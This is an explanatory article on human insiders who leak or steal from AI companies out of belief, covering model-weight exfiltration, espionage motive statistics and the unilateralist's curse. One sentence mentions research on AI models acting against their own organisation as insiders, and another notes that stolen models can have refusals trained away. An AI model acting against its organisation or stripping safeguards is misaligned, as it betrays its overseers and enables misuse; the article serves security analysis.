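# Insiders at AI companies who act on belief: openness, safety, AI sentience, balance of power and national loyalty

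## What an insider can take from an AI company, and why motive matters

An ideologically motivated insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information who breaks its trust mainly to serve a belief, cause or loyalty. Money, revenge or coercion may also play a part. Governments have long dealt with such people, but AI companies have held secrets that states want for only a few years. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others now build models that governments count as strategic assets, and they have quickly hired thousands of people to do it. Some of those people think that everyone should have the technology. Others think that their employer is reckless, that AI systems may be able to suffer, that no single company or country should hold a monopoly, or that they owe their first duty to another state. These views are lawful and common, and the security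 concern is limited to the few people who might leak, steal or sabotage because of them.

### The terms

The word "insider" covers more than employees. A contractor who maintains the machines on which a company trains its models is an insider, and so is an engineer at a partner firm with early access to an unreleased model. Insider risk, in the US government definition that *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes, is the threat that such a person will use authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly" to harm the country's security. Companies use the term for harm to themselves as well. A researcher who lets an unpublished training trick slip in a conference talk creates insider risk without a disloyal thought. (That paper and *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) both extend the idea to AI models that act against their own organisation. The insiders who act on belief are human.)

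Unauthorised disclosure means passing protected information to someone not cleared to have it, whether the press, the public, a rival or a state. For example, an employee might send a reporter the unpublished results of a safety test. Theft means taking the company's property for oneself or for someone else. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV. Sabotage means deliberately damaging a model, a training run, data or safeguards. An engineer can commit sabotage without taking anything, for example by corrupting training data so that the model learns badly.

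Whistleblowing is reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger through a channel, or in a form, that law or policy protects. Whether a disclosure counts depends on its route and legal protection, not on the person's sincerity. The nearest well-known AI example is a 2023 memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, shared with some board members after an outsider had hacked into the company. He says that OpenAI dismissed him for speaking up. OpenAI's spokesperson denied this and said that the company valued the concerns he had raised, as Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024) reports. Had he sent the same memo to a newspaper, it might have counted as unauthorised disclosure.

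### What there is to take

The most valuable single thing an insider can take is the file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND, a US research organisation, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights are the product of everything expensive about a model: the computing power, the training data and the improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief who has the file avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

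The file is large, though not large enough to protect itself. Take a model of one trillion parameters (the individual numbers) and store each in one byte:

10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte = 8 × 10¹² bits

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes

So an ordinary one-gigabit connection can copy the whole model in an afternoon. Storing the model at two bytes per parameter would double the time, while a ten-gigabit connection would cut the original time to about 13 minutes. A company can also slow the copying down. If it caps outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights at ten megabits a second, the same copy takes more than nine days, which gives monitoring staff a fair chance of noticing. This is why RAND counts size as an advantage for the defender. RAND adds that most work with a model does not require full read access to the weights,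 so a company can put an interface that resists copying between users and the weights.

Once a copy of a model has left the company, nobody can undo the leak. The original stays in place, so nothing goes missing, and whoever holds the copy can make more. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the company's other defences then no longer help. Its monitoring covers only its own service, and the new holder can remove the model's refusals with further training. A newer, better model does not cancel the harm if the worry is that somebody will use the stolen one for something terrible. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites leaks at Meta and Mistral.

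Nevo also calculates the risk of a leak if 50 employees can read the full weights and their chief executive is 98% confident in each of them. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one leak. The 98% is made up and the calculation treats the 50 people as independent, so the result is not an estimate for any real company, but it shows how quickly small doubts add up. With ten people at the same 98%, the risk falls to about 18%. Reducing it to 5% with all 50 would require the chief executive to be right about each person 99.9% of the time. No interview or background check can provide that accuracy, so it is far easier to reduce the number of people with access.

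Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to build and train a model, call for a different defence. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to them. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Some of these methods fit in a few sentences. A page of notes is perhaps three kilobytes, so a cap on outgoing traffic can't stop someone from sending it, or from reading it and remembering what it says. The same secret may be in code, a design document, a chat thread and several people's memories at once, because many engineers need it to do their jobs, and they still know it after they resign.

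Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how much information it takes to convey. They give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and say it could have leaked through an overheard phone call. OpenAI has tried to guard conversations as well as files. While it was developing its o1 model, only pre-approved staff could discuss it in shared office areas, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats*.

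The value of a stolen secret depends on who receives it. Anyone with the right hardware can use stolen weights immediately. A training method improves every later model, so it can be worth more than any one set of weights, but only to a recipient with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Others may also discover the method independently within weeks. What is worth taking therefore depends on the insider's motive. An insider who wants the public to have AI achieves little by publishing a training method that only three companies have the resources to use, while one who wants to help a rival laboratory may achieve a great deal by explaining it in conversation.

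Insiders can also take code and plans. NDTV reports that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on Slack and GitHub. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains neither the weights nor all of its code. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, says in Mint's *AI national security threat* that an outsider can learn what a company is working on, and with whom, without stealing a model.

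### How exposed the companies are

RAND's two studies each sort attackers into five classes by resources and capability, not motive, and define five levels of security against them. A lone engineer fits this scheme awkwardly because she has few resources but starts with access that a foreign intelligence service might spend years trying to get. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted seem to have recognized this, since they rated human-intelligence threats, meaning the extraction of secrets through people, as highly feasible for attackers of all five classes.

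The main remedy in the 2026 study is compartmentalisation, which means each person sees only the part of the work they need. It starts at the second level and becomes stricter from there. The third level, which leading companies could start on today according to the study, adds formal insider-threat programmes. The fourth and fifth add vetting to government standards, isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication, some of which may be impossible without state help. These restrictions burden daily work more than any measure needed to protect the model weights, because they apply to conversation.

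Both studies rest on expert judgement, so they can show which routes look easy but not how often anyone takes them. The 2024 team interviewed 32 people, only two of them specialists in insider threats, and the 2026 team drew on 20.

In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a conference room. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* quotes his lawyer, who called the allegations "wholly out of character". Early forensic reviews found no evidence that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, according to The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office*. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers say AI companies need tighter controls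 on what employees can access. The Mint article also quotes Randy Watt, whose consultancy carries out threat assessments for companies, as saying, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." His estimate is a rule of thumb, and nobody has published a count to compare it with.

The better evidence of exposure concerns how the companies operate. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had been warning its leaders and board about lax controls since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. OpenAI's shared repository was so dense that it may have deterred some intruders, but AI agents can now read through that much material. In July 2026 researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used a model from an OpenAI rival to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and reached the repository. OpenAI says it invests heavily in defending against insiders,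 criminals and states. One source told Reuters that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that by late November AI companies had turned to former intelligence staff for help. People with that background know how a foreign service finds and recruits a source, but an engineer who acts on her own conviction may have no recruiter for them to find.

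### Why motive matters

Counter-intelligence training traditionally sorts spies' motives into money, ideology, coercion and ego, or MICE for short. Ego includes vanity, the wish for excitement and resentment at being passed over. The list is easy to remember and useful to a recruiter looking for ways to influence someone, but it works poorly for classifying cases because most involve a mix of motives. For example, an engineer might think her company reckless, resent a colleague's promotion, and accept a fee from the rival who receives her files. Three of the four categories apply to her. Her own account may not settle which motive came first, because she would look better in court if she had acted on belief rather than for money. Whether an insider is "mainly" motivated by ideology, as the definition requires, will therefore be a matter of judgement in many real cases.

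A belief on its own harms nobody. Between the belief and a breach lie several further steps, and the whole chain runs like this:

1. A belief, for instance that the company is about to release a dangerous model.
2. A judgement that an unauthorised act would serve the belief: if the test results became public, the company would have to stop.
3. Access to the test results.
4. A loss of faith in the permitted routes. She has told her manager and perhaps the board, and nothing has changed, or she assumes from the start that nothing would.
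5. The act.

The order of these steps can vary. Many insiders will have had access for years before they came to hold the belief, so a check at hiring could not have found it. Most people who hold the belief never get past the first step. The reasoning most often deserves a challenge at the second step, because a person can be right that a model is dangerous but wrong that leaking a document will make anyone safer. NDTV reports an example of the fourth step: some OpenAI staff who raised security concerns came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. They lost faith in a permitted route, but this is not evidence that any of them went on to steal anything.

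Belief changes which defences work. Someone who sells secrets wants to enjoy the money, and roughly compares the price with the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Good pay therefore weakens the temptation, and the prospect of prison weakens it further. A believer is weighing a different benefit, such as lives saved or a war prevented, which a raise does not change. She may also accept being caught. Some believers would welcome a trial as a chance to make their case in public, and for them the threat of prosecution loses much of its force. Logs that identify the culprit the next morning then do little to deter the theft, and by that time the copy has already left the company.

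An insider's whole aim may be to publish a model to everyone, ending the exclusivity that gives a stolen secret its price. This takes one upload and no accomplice, whereas a spy has to keep supplying a buyer, which leaves traces such as payments, meetings, unexplained travel and a second phone.

Some controls work regardless of motive. A cap on outgoing traffic stops the seller and the believer equally well, and so does a rule that no one person can read the full weights. Motive matters for measures that screen or influence staff. Checks on debts and sudden wealth may find the seller but will usually miss the believer. A reporting channel that staff trust, and that sometimes changes a decision, won't stop someone who has been bribed, but it can stop a believer at the fourth step.

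## What the record of American spies shows about motive

If checks on debts find insiders who would sell secrets but miss those who would act on belief, a company needs some idea of how many of each to expect. AI companies have too few known cases to provide an estimate. The nearest long record is of Americans who spied on their own country, which Katherine Herbig has analysed for PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) covers 173 people who began spying between 1947 and 2007. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) extends the period to 2015 and covers 209 people.

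The 2017 figures show that belief has become a more common motive for spying since the Cold War, but among people who began spying after 1990, money was still the main motive for 25 and loyalty to another country or cause for 24. This is a smaller shift than The Washington Times (2008) described when it reported that the earlier study seemed to overturn the conventional wisdom that money is by far the most important motive.

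### How Herbig counted

PERSEREC's researchers found their cases in newspapers, magazines, biographies and existing collections of case histories, and used classified investigative files mainly to confirm details. They included people without an espionage conviction if the evidence of espionage was clear, such as those who defected, killed themselves before trial, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser offense such as mishandling documents. The database covers only American citizens and starts in 1947, so it leaves out the wartime atomic spies, some of whom did not want one country to have a monopoly on the bomb.

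Herbig groups the spies into three cohorts by the year they began spying, to place each decision in the context of its time. The first cohort covers the early Cold War, from 1947 to 1979, the second covers the later Cold War, in the 1980s, and the third runs from 1990 to the end of each study.

Several coders, working from a codebook, then judged why each person spied. When they saw more than one motive, they marked one as primary and ranked the rest. They preferred evidence from the time of the crime to what the spy said afterwards, though for some people they had only the later account. Herbig calls these judgements subjective.

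Ideology falls under "divided loyalties", which Herbig defines as a commitment to another country or cause that the person puts before the United States. A Communist and someone who loves the country of his birth therefore get the same code. The closest figure for ideology alone is the 2008 count of people committed to Communism, who made up 14% of the first cohort, 4% of the second and 14% of the third. Those in the third cohort were five people who spied for Cuba or North Korea. "Disgruntlement" means resentment, usually over treatment at work, and "ingratiation" means the wish to please someone, often a lover or a handler.

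### What the figures are

The table groups people by their main motive. "Alone" means a person had no other motive, and "mixed" means they had several and this one came first. The first three columns of figures come from the 2017 report and the last from the 2008 report. The percentages are recalculated from the counts, so a few differ from the published ones by a percentage point.

| Main motive | 1947–79 (68 people) | 1980–89 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) | 1990–2007, as counted in 2008 (37 people) |
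|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 20 alone, 10 mixed (44%) | 26 alone, 21 mixed (64%) | 7 alone, 18 mixed (37%) | 1 alone, 9 mixed (27%) |
| Divided loyalties | 8 alone, 7 mixed (22%) | 3 alone, 10 mixed (18%) | 9 alone, 15 mixed (36%) | 8 alone, 9 mixed (46%) |
| Disgruntlement | 7 alone, 5 mixed (18%) | 2 alone, 3 mixed (7%) | 2 alone, 8 mixed (15%) | 3 alone, 3 mixed (16%) |
| Ingratiation | 4 alone, 1 mixed (7%) | 1 alone, 6 mixed (9%) | 3 alone, 4 mixed (10%) | 2 alone, 2 mixed (11%) |
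| Coercion, thrills or recognition | 5 alone, 1 mixed (9%) | 2 alone (3%) | 1 alone (1%) | none |

The summaries of the two reports give other percentages, which are easy to misread. In 2008 Herbig wrote that 57% of Americans who had spied since 1990 acted solely from divided loyalties, but that is 8 of the 14 people who had a single motive. Of all 37 people, 22% acted solely from divided loyalties, and it was the only or main motive for 46%. The 2017 summary gives money 28% and divided loyalties 22%, but these are shares of the 134 motives that the coders recorded. Of the 67 people, 37 (55%) were motivated at least partly by money, 30 (45%) by divided loyalties and 20 (30%) by disgruntlement.

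The fall from 46% to 36% is real and comes from the cases added between the reports. The recent cohort grew by 30 people, while the count for money rose by 15 and the count for divided loyalties by 7.

Motives have also become more mixed. In the first cohort, 24 of 68 people had more than one motive, compared with 45 of 67 in the most recent. The clearest example is the wish for recognition, which was the main motive for only one person in the most recent cohort but played a part for 18, up from two before 1980. Coercion, the C in MICE, was the main motive for five people in the first cohort and for nobody since, so it now describes almost no American cases. According to Herbig, it declined because the Soviet bloc could no longer threaten relatives behind the Iron Curtain, and because blackmail over homosexuality lost its force as acceptance grew.

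### Why belief gained ground

One explanation for the decline in money as a motive after 1990 is that the Soviet Union, the main buyer, collapsed. It was the final recipient for 87% of the spies in the 2008 report's first cohort and 75% of those in its second, while Russia was the recipient for only 15% after 1990. Pay also fell. By the 2017 count, 35% of the first cohort received nothing, compared with 60% of the second and 68% of the third. Four earlier spies became millionaires from spying, but nobody who started after 1990 did. However, the Soviet Union was also buying secrets throughout the first cohort's period, when money was the main motive for only 44% of spies. The 1980s look like the exception, because so many young servicemen tried to sell secrets then, often without success. Compared with the early Cold War, money has been seven percentage points less common as a motive since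 1990, and divided loyalties about 14 points more common. The pay figures are also weak evidence about motive, because half of the unpaid spies in the database were caught before they could hand anything over, and only about a quarter did not want payment.

Herbig puts more weight on foreign ties. Naturalised citizens made up 16% of the 1980s cohort and 34% of the recent one, and they more often have a second country to be loyal to. The 2017 counts allow a rough test. In the 1980s, 10 of 62 native-born spies and 8 of 12 naturalised ones had divided loyalties among their motives. Had those two rates stayed the same while the mix of people changed, the recent cohort would have contained

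44 × 10/62 + 23 × 8/12 ≈ 22 people

with that motive. There were 30. With the old mix as well as the old rates the number would have been about 16, so the change in who the spies were accounts for perhaps 6 of the extra 14. The rest comes from higher rates in both groups, and among the native-born the rate nearly doubled, from 16% to 30%. Herbig herself warns against putting the increase down to naturalised citizens alone. Nor do these figures say how likely a naturalised employee is to spy. That would require the number of naturalised citizens with access to secrets, and neither report has it.

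The internet is a less convincing explanation. It helps people keep up ties abroad, which may feed divided loyalties. It also lets a volunteer approach a foreign government without walking into an embassy, and 13% of the volunteers in the 2008 report's recent cohort used it this way. But it is just as useful to people who spy for money, so it may produce more volunteers without changing their motives. Brian Regan, a satellite intelligence analyst deep in credit-card debt, used computers at his public library to look up foreign embassies, and asked for $13 million in a draft letter to Saddam Hussein.

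Herbig counts leakers with spies, which could also have raised the figure for belief. She names the wider range of offences in her 2017 report as one reason for the rise in divided loyalties. Neither can explain much of the rise. Even if the coders put divided loyalties first for all seven leakers in the recent cohort, removing them would leave 17 people out of 60, or 28%, still well above the 18% of the 1980s. And the share was higher in 2008, before most of those leakers entered the database.

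The number of leakers in the data also depends on prosecutors, so a change in policy can look like a change in how people behave. Between 2005 and 2009, agencies referred 153 leaks to the Justice Department, which indicted nobody. Under President Obama, the department then prosecuted about a dozen people, more than in all the previous decades since 1945 combined.

### Who is missing from the count

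The database includes only people whom the authorities found out about and whose cases became public. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an earlier report in the series, said that government files hold more cases than have become public, according to History News Network. Those files also leave out spies who were never detected.

Believers may well take the longest to be discovered. Between 2008 and 2017, the two Cold War cohorts grew by six people, and the number whose main motive was divided loyalties also grew by six, while the number motivated mainly by money did not change. One late addition was Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal who let an Israeli official photograph classified documents in his basement between 1979 and 1985. He took no money, and the FBI arrested him in 2008, 18 years after he retired. Six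 people is a very small sample, and the coders may have reclassified a few older cases. If the pattern holds, though, the recent cohort includes believers who have not yet been discovered, and the 36% figure is too low.

Other weaknesses could make the figure too high or too low. With 67 people, recoding three of them moves a percentage by more than four points. The cases are not independent, since a single Cuban network put five naturalised citizens into the database. Spies may also flatter themselves in court, as when Kadish told the judge that he had thought he was helping Israel without harming the United States. Even an admission of greed may not settle the question of motive. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, later said he wanted the money as proof that he was not a failure.

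### Three people who were not mainly after money

Ana Montes worked as a Cuba specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, and spied for Cuba for at least 16 years. Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1984, while she was in graduate school, and suggested that she find a job with better access. She therefore held her beliefs before she had access to the secrets. Her colleagues considered her a model employee but noticed her scorn for US policy in Latin America. They raised doubts about her more than once, and security officials decided in her favour each time.

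The FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001, sooner than it wanted, because it feared that she would pass Cuba the plans for the war in Afghanistan. She pleaded guilty and received 25 years. At her sentencing she called American policy cruel and said she had "felt morally obligated to help the island defend itself". Herbig sorts spies by when they began, so although she acted on belief, she is counted in the 1980s, the decade when money was most dominant as a motive.

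In 2013 Edward Snowden, a 29-year-old contractor for the National Security Agency, gave details of its surveillance programmes to the reporter Glenn Greenwald and the film-maker Laura Poitras. He has said that he wanted the public to be able to judge the programmes for itself. US prosecutors charged him, but he was in Russia and had not been tried when Herbig wrote in 2017. She therefore discusses him but leaves him out of the 209, so his case does not affect her percentages.

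The seven leakers she does include give a better idea of how such people reason. Five strongly objected to something they saw at work. Five, though not all the same people, enjoyed being the expert a journalist or lobbyist needed, and three thought they were helping people they sympathised with. Matthew Diaz, a Navy lawyer at Guantanamo Bay, believed that the government was unlawfully keeping detainees from their lawyers. In 2005 he printed the names of 551 detainees, hid the pages in a valentine card and posted it anonymously to a civil-rights lawyer in New York. He later admitted that he could have objected in other ways, and said he was ashamed of not having signed his name.

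Herbig's series ends in 2015, and nobody appears to have published a comparable count of motives for later years. A Cato Institute risk analysis runs to 2019, but its subject is espionage and immigration. Newer cases therefore have to be examined one at a time, and Nathan Laatsch's fits the old categories badly.

Laatsch was an IT specialist in the DIA's Insider Threat Division, which is meant to catch employees who give away secrets. In March 2025 he emailed an offer of classified information to what he took to be a friendly foreign government, and an undercover FBI agent answered. According to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty to trying to give classified*, he copied secrets from his screen onto notebook paper and carried some of the notes out in his socks and lunchbox. On 1 May he left a thumb drive with nine documents in a park in Arlington, Virginia. Agents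 arrested him on 29 May, after he had sent more. The court papers do not name the country, which news reports identify as Germany.

He wanted citizenship in return. He wrote that he did not need "material compensation" but was "not opposed to other compensation", as Gokmen (2026) reports in *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info*. The Washington Post attributed the offer to disagreements with the Trump administration, according to a summary quoted by the forum user C0RI0LANUS (2026) in *Ex-DIA IT Specialist Pleads Guilty to Espionage*. His motive would be hard to classify because he rejected his own government's politics without any known loyalty to Germany, and citizenship is a form of compensation.

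He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026, according to *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* (Cullum, 2026). The maximum penalty is life in prison, but under the plea agreement he will recommend at least 11 years and prosecutors will recommend no more than 18. A judge will sentence him on 27 January 2027, and *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case* (Belmore, 2026) also gives that month for the sentencing.

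### What carries over to AI companies

These percentages can't be applied to AI companies. Nearly all of these people took government secrets, and most took them to foreign states. The database leaves out non-citizens, whom AI companies employ in large numbers. It also doesn't count how many people had access to secrets, so it can't be used to calculate a rate per employee to compare with one for AI companies. It includes few thefts from companies, and only one of its 209 people was convicted of economic espionage. He was Dongfan Chung, an aerospace engineer who took home roughly 300,000 pages from Boeing over about 20 years, to keep or to send to China. He had written to a Chinese contact that he regretted contributing nothing to the motherland. His prosecution moved slowly, partly because the papers belonged to Boeing but carried no classification mark. An AI company's model weights would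 usually also be company property with no classification mark.

Many AI cases would never enter a record like Herbig's. A researcher who sends a reporter an unpublished safety test may break her contract without committing espionage. If the company dismisses her quietly, nobody outside will learn about the dismissal or the reason for it.

The way motives combine seems more likely to carry over to AI companies, since it doesn't depend on working for a government. Of the 24 recent spies whose main motive was loyalty to another country or cause, 15 had at least one other motive. Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor who leaked intelligence on North Korea, told the FBI that the reporter had "exploited my vanity". An AI researcher with real worries about safety may also like being the person journalists call, and that could be what finally leads her to disclose information. If so, a company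 that takes her expertise seriously may reduce the temptation without changing her beliefs.

Half of the recent spies were 40 or older when they began, and nobody was under 20, so many had probably passed their first background check years earlier. According to History News Network, the 2002 report suggested spending more on the continuing assessment of experienced staff and less on new applicants. AI companies have grown too fast to have many long-serving employees, but a researcher's views can change quickly when the technology does. The Montes case shows the risk of relying on reassessment alone, since her colleagues reported their doubts and the officials who looked into them cleared her.

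## Why well-meaning people acting alone disclose too much

Sella Nevo's calculation that 50 trusted employees add up to a 64% chance of a leak doesn't require any of them to be dishonest. All 50 might want what is best for the world and differ only in their guesses about what a leak would do. Whoever has the most optimistic guess then decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several people share a goal, each estimates the value of an act with some error, and any one of them can act without the others' agreement. Harmful acts then happen too often, even if nobody is selfish or biased towards optimism.

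In one of the paper's examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences, or help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. Soon the details are widely known. Ten engineers at an AI company who know a dangerous training method are in much the same situation.

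The paper also gives real cases. Until the late 1970s perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that this secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite. They pieced the mechanism together and published it because they judged that the benefit outweighed the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the bomb. Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong. They are surer that Thomas Austin, a livestock farmer, was wrong to import a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting in 1859. Many other people could have imported rabbits, and a decision by any one of them was enough to bring the animals in.

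### The formula

Call the true value of an act V*, which is negative if the act does harm. Each of N people sees V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and acts if her estimate is above zero. Let p be the chance that one person misjudges a harmful act as good. She holds back with probability 1 − p, all N people hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, and so

P(at least one person acts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

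Finding p requires an assumption about the errors. The paper uses a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so the unit of value is roughly the size of an ordinary misjudgement. Suppose V* = −1. A person gets the sign wrong only if her error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. For ten people:

1 − (1 − 0.16)^10 ≈ 82%

The table repeats the calculation for acts that are more and less harmful.

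| True value of the act | 1 person | 5 people | 10 people | 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 98% | 99.9% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 82% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 21% | 37% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.7% |

These figures are not forecasts for any company, because nobody has measured the value of a leak against the size of the errors people make in judging it. They do show that in a group of 20, someone is almost certain to take a mildly harmful action, though a plainly terrible one remains rare. The curse therefore matters most for disclosures that informed people disagree about, which include many that an AI researcher might consider.

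This problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. Condorcet's jury theorem describes an advantage of large groups. If people are right more often than not and err independently, their average estimate gets closer to the truth as the group grows. But their highest estimate moves further above the truth, and when anyone can act alone, the highest estimate determines whether someone acts.

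In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asks whether creating horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in a laboratory was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He warns that the consequences could in theory be unconscionable if one scientist in 100 pursued work that should be left alone.

### How much caution would correct it

Suppose ten people want to keep the total risk at the 16% that a single person would pose. Each may then misjudge with a probability q such that

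(1 − q)^10 = 0.84, which gives q ≈ 1.7%

A normally distributed error exceeds 2.1 standard deviations about 1.7% of the time. Since the true value is −1, an error that large produces an estimate of about +1.1. Each person should therefore act only if their estimate is above zero by more than the size of an ordinary misjudgement.

This caution prevents fewer good disclosures than one might expect. If a disclosure is really worth +1, each of the ten now has a 45% chance of making it, and the chance that at least one does is 99.8%. Even a mildly good disclosure, worth +0.2, would happen 86% of the time. But the correction depends on knowing how many others could act. If an employee applies the ten-person standard but is the only one who has seen the document, a disclosure worth +1 happens only 45% of the time.

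Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold slightly differently. They assume that the true values of possible acts are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and look for the rule that does the most good overall. A person alone should act on any positive estimate. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

### Talking, discounting and deferring

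In general, the paper recommends the principle of conformity. Someone acting for the common good should reduce her likelihood of acting alone, or of blocking others alone, to the level at which the curse would be expected to disappear if everyone did the same. The paper discusses three ways to do this.

People who disagree only because they have seen different things may be able to settle the matter by sharing their data and reasoning. But discussion takes time, and those who could act may not know who the others are. Sometimes talking is itself the risky disclosure. Dividing an AI company's work into compartments lowers the risk by reducing N, but it also makes discussion harder, because it stops an engineer from checking her alarm with a colleague who knows enough to correct it.

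A person can also discount her own estimate without talking to anyone. Her choice makes a difference only if nobody else would act, so she should ask what it would mean if nobody else did. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a forum post, works this out for people deciding whether to publish a risky paper. Take five people who start with no view either way and whose private impressions are right 75% of the time. One thinks publication would be good. If the other four would each have published on a favourable impression, and none has, then all four must have had unfavourable ones. The chance that she is right is

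1 ÷ (1 + 3³) = 1/28, or less than 4%

But the others can reason the same way. If everyone holds back regardless of their impression, their silence no longer reveals what they think, and she again has only her own judgement to rely on. The post shows that they should randomise instead. In a group of 15, each person with a favourable impression should publish about 15% of the time. This lowers the chance that someone publishes a harmful paper from 99% to about 43%, which is still high. A majority vote among the same 15 people would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

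Few people will let chance decide whether they act on their conscience, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do the calculations. Their more practical suggestion is to "comply in action, defy in thought", which means deferring to others in what one does while keeping one's own opinion. Almost any rule that takes the decision away from the most optimistic person would remove the bias towards action. Even letting the tallest person decide would do so, though nobody would accept that rule.

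The more realistic options are to follow existing laws and institutions, to hold a majority vote, or, if a vote is impossible, to act only if one expects a majority would agree. For five people and an act worth −1, a majority vote reduces the risk that the act goes ahead from 58% to about 3%, because at least three people would have to make the same mistake. Groups can also create an institution where none exists. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

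Any vote, real or imagined, requires deciding who gets to vote. Restricting it to those able to act may skew the result, because people who thought the whole project a bad idea may never have acquired the ability. This is a real concern at AI companies, since researchers who think nobody should build such systems can refuse to work there. Including everyone affected is fairer but brings in people who can't judge the secret without being told it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proposes a way round this in a footnote. The insider imagines that outsiders know what she knows, and asks whether most of them would then want it released to a world that doesn't know it.

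### Colleagues who make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that people's errors are independent, which is rarely true within one company. Colleagues read the same internal memos, listen to the same leaders and often own the same shares. Suppose that half the variance in each person's error comes from a source that all ten share. For an act worth −1, the chance that someone acts falls from 82% to about 54%. If all the variance came from that source, the ten would always reach the same judgment, and the chance would be 16%, the same as for one person.

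So correlation weakens the curse, but it also weakens the group remedies, because a vote can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* describes a population where 90% take their opinion from one guru. An act the guru approves of then looks like the will of the majority, though only one person has thought about it. The minority may seem reckless even if its members reached their view independently. Deference works only if people keep saying what they think. The commenter advises thinking independently but acting together, which is close to the paper's slogan.

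Colleagues' silence is also weaker evidence than the five-person calculation implies. An employee who sees that nobody else has leaked a safety report might conclude that everyone who read it judged a leak harmful. But some may have only skimmed it, and others may think it should be public but fear losing their jobs or hope that somebody else will leak it.

Another commenter on the same post points out a different weakness, that the result follows only if everyone is judging the common good. If one engineer wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe and another wants the company to win its market, the first can learn little about whether disclosure is safe from the second's reluctance to disclose. Unselfish people can also have different values. Two of them may agree about everything a published model would do but disagree about whether the freedom to use it is worth the harm.

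The size of the errors also matters. If the typical error were half as large, only 2% of people would be tempted by an act worth −1, instead of 16%, and the chance that at least one of ten people would act would be 21% instead of 82%. It is much harder to predict what strangers will do with a powerful model than to check whether a company ran a test it claimed to have run. The curse is therefore a much better argument against publishing a dangerous capability on one's own judgement than against reporting a clear breach of the rules.

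### One person can also block a good act

The argument does not always favour caution. If every member of a group has a veto, the most pessimistic person decides, and the same formula applies with the sign reversed. If an act is worth +1 and each of ten people has a 16% chance of thinking it harmful, there is an 82% chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members can each veto a resolution, though they grant that some vetoes reflect national interests.

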